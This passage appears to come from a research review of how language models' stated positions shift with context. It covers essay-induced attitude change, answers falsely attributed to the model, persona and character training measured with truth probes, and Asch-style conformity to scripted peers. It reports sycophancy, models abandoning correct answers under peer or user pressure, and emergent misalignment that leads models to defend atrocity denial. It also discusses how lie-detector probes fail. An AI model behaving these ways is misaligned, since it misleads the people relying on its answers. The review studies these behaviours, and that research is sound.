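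In the researchers' first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution, a topic in statistics. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and added, "Please do not base your answers on the prior task". They asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, giving its true perceptions based on its broad knowledge. Its average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after a hostile one, and almost exactly at the mean after the statistics essay. The statistics essay serves as a control, like the unrelated task in the drift formula, so writing an essay does not by itself explain the shift.

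The second experiment had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that they already had enough of one kind and the other would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

| Essay | No choice | Nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
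| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's d | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Cohen's d divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. Values of 3 or 4 are far larger than those in the human experiments, but the comparison exaggerates the model's effect. People differ from one another, which widens the spread, whereas these were repeated runs of one model. A high d can therefore mean that GPT-4o's answers shifted very consistently but not very far. About three-quarters of the gap also appeared when GPT-4o had no choice, which is unusual in people.

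Lehr and colleagues accept that the result of the first experiment could simply be a context window effect. A model predicts each token from the preceding text, so praise in the context makes further praise more likely. They argue that this effect should not depend on whether the model chose the essay. The effect of choice could also have come from better essays in the choice condition, so they had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but leave open how closely its behaviour reflects the mechanisms of human attitude change.

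### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that every effect in a language model works through the context window, so a context window effect cannot be an alternative to some other explanation. They also reran the first experiment three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user pasted it into a message. They used the chat interface, the programming interface, and a single block of text containing the whole exchange, with the essay labelled as the model's or the user's. In all three versions, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the tone of the essay, whoever had written it.

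In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating GPT-4o as a person. They say they described it as mimicking human dissonance and did not call it sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s commentary.

Both groups agree that GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay. The effect of choice also stands, because Cummins and colleagues reran only the first experiment and did not test it. How to interpret that effect is less clear, because the two conditions differed in wording as well as in the choice they offered, and small changes of wording can alter a model's output for reasons that have nothing to do with a self. Trying several wordings of each instruction would help to settle this, as would adding a condition in which someone else had chosen the essay.

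The commentary's own experiment is also limited, because an effect that appears in every condition can still be stronger in some of them. Experiments that keep the text fixed and change only its label are better suited to the narrower question of whether authorship adds anything.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran such an experiment on seven models, using 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions. They first had a model write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question, and if it was right, they showed it the argument. Half the time, they added a note saying that the model itself had written this reasoning when asked the same question earlier. The note made all seven models give up correct answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its correct answers without the note and 30.4% with it. The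 increase was largest in Qwen3.5-4B, from 64.3% to 83.0%, and only about 1 point in Gemma-4-26B.

The note left out that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for the wrong option. A model that took the note at face value would have believed it had once reached a different conclusion, which is some evidence against its current answer. So part of the increase could be a reasonable response to misleading information. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the results might differ with them on.

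Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model more stubborn. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer than when it was hidden. When the researchers said that the answer came from another model of similar size, showing it had no significant effect. Models then changed their minds in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

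Searches found no rerun of the Putin experiment on newer models. The nearest follow-up, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first rated a dilemma from 1 to 7. The researchers then asked again, with a note that falsely gave the previous answer as one of the six numbers the model had not favoured. They attributed this invented answer to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. They counted a model as committed if it now gave the invented answer a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

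| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models were influenced much less. When the note presented the number as a model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 committed in 12% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max in 42%. All five still gave more weight to an answer labelled as their own than to one labelled as another AI's, by 5 to 27 points. Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, but their newer group includes Phi-4, which they class with the older models in another experiment, so age may not fully explain the difference.

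Much of the effect came from the word "your". On a subset of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of cases when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but in only 13.3% without "your". Keeping "your" and dropping "Note that" gave 24.2%, so the large effect in GPT-4o required both. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough, and neither wording had much effect on the two GPT-5.4 models.

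The researchers then added an argument for the model's original answer. In seven of the eight models, between 26% and 47% of the commitments survived this, though Wang and Koch call them remarkably durable. The new prompt had also repeated the invented answer, which should have helped the commitments survive.

These results matter for drift because when a model predicts a consensus, such as "most people would say yes", it writes the sentence itself but describes other people's views. Wang and Koch included one condition that resembles this, in which the prompt said that "some people" found the invented position reasonable. GPT-4o committed to the position in 29% of cases, compared with 90% when the same position appeared as its own earlier answer. If a model treats its predictions similarly, it may give them much less weight than its own past answers. But in this condition the opinion came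 from the prompt rather than the model, and it was attributed to "some people" rather than a majority.

Lehr and colleagues' consistency effect may also be less automatic than the size of their results suggests. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate participants in classic experiments on attitude change. The simulated participants changed their attitudes when their instructions built in a psychological theory, such as dissonance, but a minimal version without such a theory did not change in any condition. Those attitudes belonged to characters, so the result is weak evidence about what a model states as itself.

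### Debating, reading and doing research

Geng and colleagues studied much longer contexts. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task, and asked for its position again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides for up to ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other using an assigned strategy, such as giving facts. In the reading task, a model read books or other long texts by political and historical figures. In the research task, it searched for material and wrote a report. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The norms column covers appeals to what other people think or expect, including evidence that a view is widespread.

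| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Persuasion with norms | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

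The debate and reading columns are not directly comparable. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, while the reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions on politics. The researchers also picked requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and answers on which models disagree may be easier to change. The design has no unrelated control task, so the figures may overstate the effect of each activity.

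In a debate, the context contains the model's own arguments as well as its opponent's. GPT-5 changed more than half of its positions after debating, and its agreement moved an average of 29 points from where it started on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model simply followed what it had written, debating should have hardened its position, so an opponent's words can influence a model more than its own. Most of the shift under persuasion came in the first few rounds.

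Models shifted toward the politics of the texts they read. The shifts were larger after conservative texts, probably because the models leaned progressive to begin with and had further to move. Models shifted less when they did research. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, and so never read a whole book.

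They also tested whether facts in the texts caused the shift. On a small selected set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions after reading conservative texts. It still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. They take this to mean that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But the 200 sentences on their own also produced a 90% shift, so for Grok 4 either part of the text was enough. DeepSeek-V3.1's shift, in contrast, fell from 16.7% to 6.7% with the sentences blanked out. Each figure is based on three texts and ten questions, so these differences are rough.

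When a model's answer changes, its internal representations may change too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, though its representations of unrelated information mostly stayed the same.

How long a shift lasts is less well studied, because Geng and colleagues measured it immediately after the task. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) uses a stricter design, asking for a model's position before an argument, straight after it and at the end. It counts the persuasion as successful only if the model still holds the new position at the end. It also has two controls, a neutral prompt and a condition with no added text. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark that tracks opinions over many sessions, also tests whether models can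 tell new evidence from conversational pressure.

### The latest text or the majority

In nearly all of these experiments, the text in the context that changed the model's answers did not represent a majority. The Putin essays argued one side, and the political books gave one author's views. A model that follows such texts is responding to what it has just read or written rather than siding with a majority.

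Only the norms strategy could appeal to how many people hold a view, and it had no clear advantage. It changed fewer of GPT-5's positions than the facts strategy did (62.9% against 72.7%) and slightly more of DeepSeek-V3.1's. But Geng and colleagues let the persuading models choose their own wording, so the strategy does not isolate the effect of a majority.

After a model has written that most people believe knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, it would give the same answer whether it followed the latest text or the majority. An experimenter could separate the two by having the model first predict the majority view and then write a paragraph explaining the minority view. If the model's own answer moves toward the minority, the latest text has more influence. If it moves toward the majority despite that paragraph, the prediction itself influences the answer. Reversing the order in half of the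 conversations would show how much the order matters.

Armstrong's results point to another confound, which is that a model may answer yes about itself because it has just answered yes about other people. Asking half of the time whether most people *doubt* the claim would guard against this. A model that rates the claim as widely believed would then answer no, and repeating that no would move its next answer away from the majority view.

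## Playing a character and training on another person's views

When a model plays a character, the character's claims enter the context as the model's own words, which could affect what the model later says as itself. The effect could come only from having those lines in the context, or it could involve a change in what the model represents as true. Researchers have looked for such a change with truth probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones.

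A model's predictions about a person may not match how it plays that person. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age affect the amount of money people entrust to a stranger in an economic game. The models then played 50 characters with those traits. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median rank correlation between the patterns in its predictions and its role-play was only about 0.5, and in one version the age pattern in its role-play was the exact reverse of what it had predicted. Findings about how models play personas may therefore not hold for how they predict people's behavior.

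### Historical characters with false beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed (for Darwin, that the ether carries light waves) and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what a model represents as true, the model should start to represent the claims he would have believed as truer than the ones he would have rejected.

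The probe computes a score, w·h + b, from the activations h at the last token of a statement. The researchers fitted the weights w and offset b on 800 true and 800 false statements. For most comparisons, they rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the characters in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
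- Up to 32 questions and answers in the context gave biographical facts without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short statement of the character's voice and worldview. The model learned to prefer answers that followed it over its own out-of-character answers, and then trained on self-descriptions written as the character.

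For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice. This produces emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training.

Prompting and fine-tuning both got Llama to play the character. It identified itself as the character in 100% of answers after prompting and 98.4% after fine-tuning, but only half the time with 32 facts in the context. To test commitment, the researchers presented a false claim as something the model had said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows how far the probe score moved toward "true", how often the model defended the claim, and how often its answer to the dependent question fitted the claim.

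| Training | Probe shift, Llama | Defended, Llama | Fitted the claim, Llama | Probe shift, Qwen | Defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.04 | 17.3% |
| Character training | 0.12 or 0.20, depending on the layer | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.09 | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.15 | 43% |

Models given the character only through a prompt or examples defended its beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned models did. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow.

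The challenge appeals to other people's views, so a model might retract out of deference to the experts. But the fine-tuned Llama models deferred more on some kinds of claims than on others. They defended 64.9% of the true claims their characters would have accepted, compared with 14.2% of the characters' false beliefs and 0.5% of the false claims the characters would have rejected. They also often retracted while still speaking in character, so dropping character under pressure doesn't fully explain the low figure for false beliefs.

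The results of character training are harder to interpret because the character's prompt stayed in place during the tests. A model that defends the ether 62% of the time may only be playing the character better. The probe results suggest that training did more than that, but the size of the effect depends on the scoring method. At one layer of Llama, scores for the characters' false beliefs rose relative to the matched claims by 0.04 with the original model's probe, by 0.20 with a probe retrained on the character-trained model, and by 0.39 with the original probe rescaled to that model. Character-trained Llama models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did.

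The emergent misalignment row covers different claims. Its probe shifts cover statements that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them, while its defence rates also include harmless falsehoods, such as errors about capital cities. These models defended false claims of every kind at high rates, so part of the 56% reflects a general tendency to defend false claims. The probe shift was more selective, at 0.29 for denial of atrocities and 0.01 for plain facts in Llama. With the same settings and about 7,000 examples each, a Llama model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, while a misaligned one defended 45.8% of its false claims, so the amount of training does not explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a historical character is a role the model already contains, while emergent misalignment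 changes the model's picture of the world.

### Protecting the character's false beliefs

Taking on a character generally lowered the probe scores of all kinds of statement, including true ones, but it lowered the character's own false beliefs least. Sturgeon and colleagues measure this selective protection as

protection gap = (change for false claims the character believed) − (change for false claims it rejected)

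The gap is how much more the second group falls than the first. In Llama it was 0.86 after prompting, 0.93 after fine-tuning, 0.46 with examples in context and 0.56 after character training. These are raw probe scores, so they can't be compared with the shifts in the table. Protection is also much weaker than belief. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, while truths the characters would have accepted averaged 0.86.

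The model seems to represent what the character would endorse separately from what is true. A second classifier distinguished claims the character believed from those it rejected with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction in the activations was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003). This fits Steele and colleagues' finding that models use separate routers for a person's belief and for the facts.

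Some of the protection may depend little on the particular character. With 32 facts about the right person, Llama showed a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about the other characters and about 0.33 for neutral encyclopedia facts. Qwen showed a positive gap only with facts about the right person. The Llama figures are open to doubt because they come from layer 30, where the researchers found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The same doubt applies to their finding that models defended claims with higher probe scores somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.21), which they also measured at layer 30.

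### What a truth probe may be measuring

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, and truth is rarely the only difference between them. True statements also tend to be more probable, and a model that makes them is usually following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, a model gave a true answer as a helpful assistant and a false one in character. The researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt so that a probe could not use the prompt to separate them.

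They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something else a probe might be tracking. In the first, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the second, the model plays someone who privately believes the falsehood. In the third, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets and is shown answering "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would score 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false answer higher.

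| What the probe was trained on | Both answers under the character's prompt | False answer more probable | Character believes the falsehood | False answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' own mix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

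The probe in the first row is much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, since both were trained on plain statements from the same earlier research. The first-row probe's scores are a reason to distrust small shifts in Sturgeon and colleagues' results. However, their own probe ranked simple true statements above false ones 92% of the time in chat format, at the deeper of their two Llama layers.

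The last row is better evidence that role-play is shallow. Von Klinski and colleagues trained this probe partly on cases where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. The probe still distinguished true answers from false ones almost perfectly under a character's prompt, and it never scored below 0.90 in any of the three models tested. So a model told to play a flat-earther still represents which answer it would have given as an assistant. The probe may have weaknesses that these tests missed, since the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 31B passed all three conflict tests almost perfectly and then scored 0.17 under the character's prompt.

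Longer conversations may work differently. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* also trained its probe partly on conversations that call for wrong answers. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

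The researchers interpret this as role-play and not as a change in what the model knows, because the representations changed so easily with the role. A probe reading can therefore depend on who is currently speaking, at least for claims about the topic of the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues may have found so little change because they used single questions with the character named in the prompt. Nobody has tested both kinds of role-play with the same probe and the same claims.

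### Training on someone's reactions

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects can outlast any one conversation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with beliefs about oneself in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts, copes, pays attention and explains events. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events like a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on reactions written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

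Clinicians wrote the test questionnaire, which had six possible replies per item, one for each belief. The researchers treated the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Before training, models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average across 60 items about matters the training did not cover, such as coping and attention. Training on that belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points in all ten models. But the new pattern depended little on the situation. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular.

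Wu and colleagues also trained models on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam. This shifted Llama 3.1 8B's answers about itself by 16.5 points, about three-quarters of the 22.0-point shift when the sentences were the model's own replies. Two other models showed a similar pattern. The sentences had even less effect (13.8 points) as entries in the model's own first-person thought record, so grammar doesn't explain the difference.

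The training prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44 to 88% of the shift remained. Behaviour also changed, with models trained to be incapable less likely to state knowledge they still had. They picked "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to be capable on factual questions that both answered correctly when they had to choose.

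Conformity did not change. Wu and colleagues had predicted that any effect on agreeing with a user's wrong answer would be largest for the beliefs about being lovable, but the differences between the unlovable and lovable versions were small and changed sign across the five sets of trained models. The test involved one user and no majority, and it could not detect an increase shared by both versions. On a related measure, Llama 3.1 8B versions with negative beliefs changed their answers after pushback 11 to 47 points more often than their positive counterparts, while in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B the difference was at most about 1 point. A trained belief can therefore make a model give way more easily, depending on the model and the kind of pressure.

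### Political characters and users with opinions

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models keep their assigned views when a user disagrees. They gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and asked for their opinion on 450 invented news events. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a first-person opinion from the user, and some did both. Three other models rated the answers on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

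The persona accounted for roughly 11 to 25% of the variation in a model's political position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user shifted it. So a right-wing persona starts the model further to the right, and a user with left-wing views then shifts it about as much as they otherwise would. A test of drift in a model with a persona would need the model's direct answer with that same persona as its baseline. Otherwise the persona's politics could be mistaken for conformity, or hide it.

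The same experiment comes close to testing whether a model moves toward an opinion it has predicted. Without any persona, 13 models responded to users who had stated no view on the event. The description of each user's group gave its general politics, so the models had to infer the user's view. All 13 moved toward the inferred view. The table shows how far apart each model's answers were for right-wing and left-wing users.

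| Model | Only the user's group given | Only the user's opinion given |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi moved away from the stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that followed the inferred view more tended to follow the stated one less (rank correlation −0.76). When a user from a strongly conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, though the judges agreed less on answers to such prompts.

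This suggests that a model's resistance to opinions it is told may be a poor predictor of its resistance to opinions it infers, but it is not yet evidence of conformity drift. The prompt stated that the analysis was for this particular user, which encourages a tailored answer, and the inferred view was that of one person rather than a majority. The models also never wrote the inferred view down, as they would when making an explicit prediction.

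### Ending the role

Searches found no study in which a model speaks as a character, is told that the role-play is over, and then gives its own view of the character's claims. Sturgeon and colleagues left the character's prompt in place when they tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models. Wu and colleagues removed the prompt, but only after training had changed the model's weights.

The nearest result is in an appendix to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its answers. They followed this with a scripted reply criticising the earlier claims. The probe scores for questions about chakras then moved a long way back toward the correct answers but did not fully recover. Because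 of the critical reply, this change reflects a correction as well as the end of a role.

Two other papers suggest that playing a character can affect a model's later behavior. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) switched the personality of vision-language models in mid-conversation and found that the new personality was usually weaker than when it was the only one assigned. A model told to be low in openness scored 1.0 on that trait in a fresh conversation and 2.3 after playing a character high in openness. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined AI agents that keep a persona over long periods. It found that when an agent's preceding conversation with a person strongly reflected the persona, removing the persona's instructions was not enough to detach the agent from it. Both papers measured personality or identity, not beliefs about the world.

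The missing test would be simple to run. A user could have a model answer questions as Darwin, tell it the role-play is over, and then ask for its own view on whether the ether exists. In a control conversation, the model would describe Darwin's views in the third person, so that the same claims appear without role-play. Half of the characters should hold the common view on a question and half an unpopular one, to distinguish drift toward the majority from continued repetition of what the character said.

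## Answers attributed to peers, and the same answers with no speaker

In the scripted-peer test, a model answers a question alone, reads the answers of several peers who all disagree with it, and then answers again. The experimenter writes the peers' answers in advance, much as Asch told his actors what to say, so every model faces the same pressure. Whether the results carry over to peers that a model only simulates depends on how much of the effect comes from attributing the answers to peers and how much comes from seeing a different answer at all.

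Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, argue that scripting the peers' answers makes a single exchange only slightly less realistic. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so a scripted answer is the same input as a live peer's answer with the same wording.

### How often models give way

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. It used ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the feeling Anna can't shake when she sees trigonometry problems on her exam. Each model first filled each blank 100 times, and the words it wrote at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from the tested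 model's favourite.

The test questions offered two of these words and two fillers. Each model answered every question 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the same word. That word was always whichever of the two the model had picked less often alone. The table shows how much more often the models picked it when ten participants had chosen it.

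| Word paired with the model's favourite | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another of its preferred words | 49 |
| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 |

When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it most often chose "dread" for Anna's feeling and never chose "anxiety". It chose "anxiety" 96% of the time when five participants had chosen it, and 68% of the time when ten had. It never chose "excitement", however many participants had.

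When a single participant preferred a different word, the models shifted toward it by an average of 22 points. The average shift grew with up to five participants and then levelled off. With ten, it ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash, though each of these averages covers only eight questions. On two questions, a model moved significantly away from the group's word.

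None of these shifts is clearly a mistake. "Dread" and "anxiety" both fit the sentence, and other people's choices are a sensible way to decide between them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

For questions with a right answer, the best figures come from models with published weights. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 such models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options). They counted how often a model switched to the peers' wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly alone.

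| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong peers and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. On MMLU, four wrong peers overturned between 1.8% and 83.7% of a model's correct answers, depending on the model. This rate fell as the models' accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64) but had no relation to the number of parameters in use (0.01). Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model can reasonably abandon, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4%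 on GPQA.

Soffer and colleagues found a lower conformity rate, 13.3%, in 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters that were each shown wrong answers from seven peers. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, school science questions and logic puzzles. Conformity depends so heavily on how hard the questions are for a model that the rate in one experiment is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

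### Group labels and allies

Soffer and colleagues also varied who the peers were. They told each model which group it belonged to and labelled every peer's answer with a group. The groups were Blue and Green, AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models. In some conditions, one of the seven peers was an ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of label.

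| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The least informative label had the largest effect. Models in Group Blue followed a Group Green majority only 4.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for unlabelled peers. When the majority was labelled as human, models followed it 11.8% of the time, which is not significantly below the rate for unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that either training teaches models to take human input seriously or models already assume unlabelled participants are human.

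In Asch's experiments, one truthful ally cut errors to a quarter of their previous level, but an unlabelled ally made little difference on average here (14.1% conformity with one, 13.3% without). Five of the smaller models conformed more when they had an ally, while all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less. Models with up to 14 billion parameters mostly kept following the wrong answer until the correct peers nearly outnumbered the wrong ones.

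Hussain and Nielbo found a clearer benefit when one of the four peers gave the correct answer. Conformity fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. When the dissenter gave a different wrong answer instead, the models kept hardly any more of their correct answers than when all four peers agreed. A dissenter therefore seems to help by giving the correct answer, not just by breaking the unanimity.

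When peers had group labels, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%, possibly because the contrast drew attention to the groups. Safety credentials had a stronger effect. Models with no stated credential followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the prompt described its members as safety-certified, and 6.2% when it described them as uncertified. The highest rate, 35.8%, occurred when the majority had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it.

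These models had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues let them reason first, conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%, and most of the label effects disappeared. Current models that reason by default may therefore be less affected by labels. The results still suggest that predicting other AI systems' answers could affect a model differently from predicting people's answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

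### The no-source condition

A prompt that attributes an answer to a peer gives the model both a speaker and another answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the effects of the two by removing the speaker and keeping the answer.

The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, covering school science, advanced exam subjects, popular misconceptions and reasoning puzzles. Each model answered a question, and its answer stayed in the context. The researchers then inserted six lines that all asserted the same option and asked the question again. When the asserted option was wrong, it was the wrong option to which the model had assigned the highest probability. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, which avoids the randomness of sampling.

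In the no-source condition, each line read "The answer is B", under a heading indicating only that the text had appeared before the final answer. Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people ("Person 1: The answer is B"), to named people chatting about the question, or to a panel of expert professors. Two baselines contained no asserted answer. One was a request to double-check, and the other was a set of six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully. In the table, harmful revision is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after wrong assertions, and beneficial revision is the share of initially wrong answers that became correct after correct assertions.

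| What the model read before answering again | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same assertions from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Similar assertions from named people in conversation | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| The same assertions from an expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

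Most of the effect occurred even when the wrong answer had no speaker. Attributing that answer to numbered people lowered harmful revision by 9 points overall. The rate fell in Mistral 7B and all three Qwen2.5 models, but rose in Llama 3.1 8B (from 68.6% to 77.8%) and Gemma 2 9B (from 42.0% to 48.5%). The expert panel added 13 points to the no-source rate, mostly because of the sentence that introduced the panel. Without that sentence, putting the word "Expert" in front of each line made little difference.

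The models were responding to the answer itself. When the lines gave an option that didn't exist, such as E in a question with four options, harmful revision was only 15.2%. When the six lines were paraphrases of one another, it was 65.9%, almost the same as with identical lines. Hu and Qu also tested two of the models with the options hidden, so that they had to answer in their own words. Harmful revision was then 75.4% with no speaker, and the expert panel added only 2 points. But just asking the models to double-check produced about 49% in that test, so the assertion added much less than it did in multiple choice.

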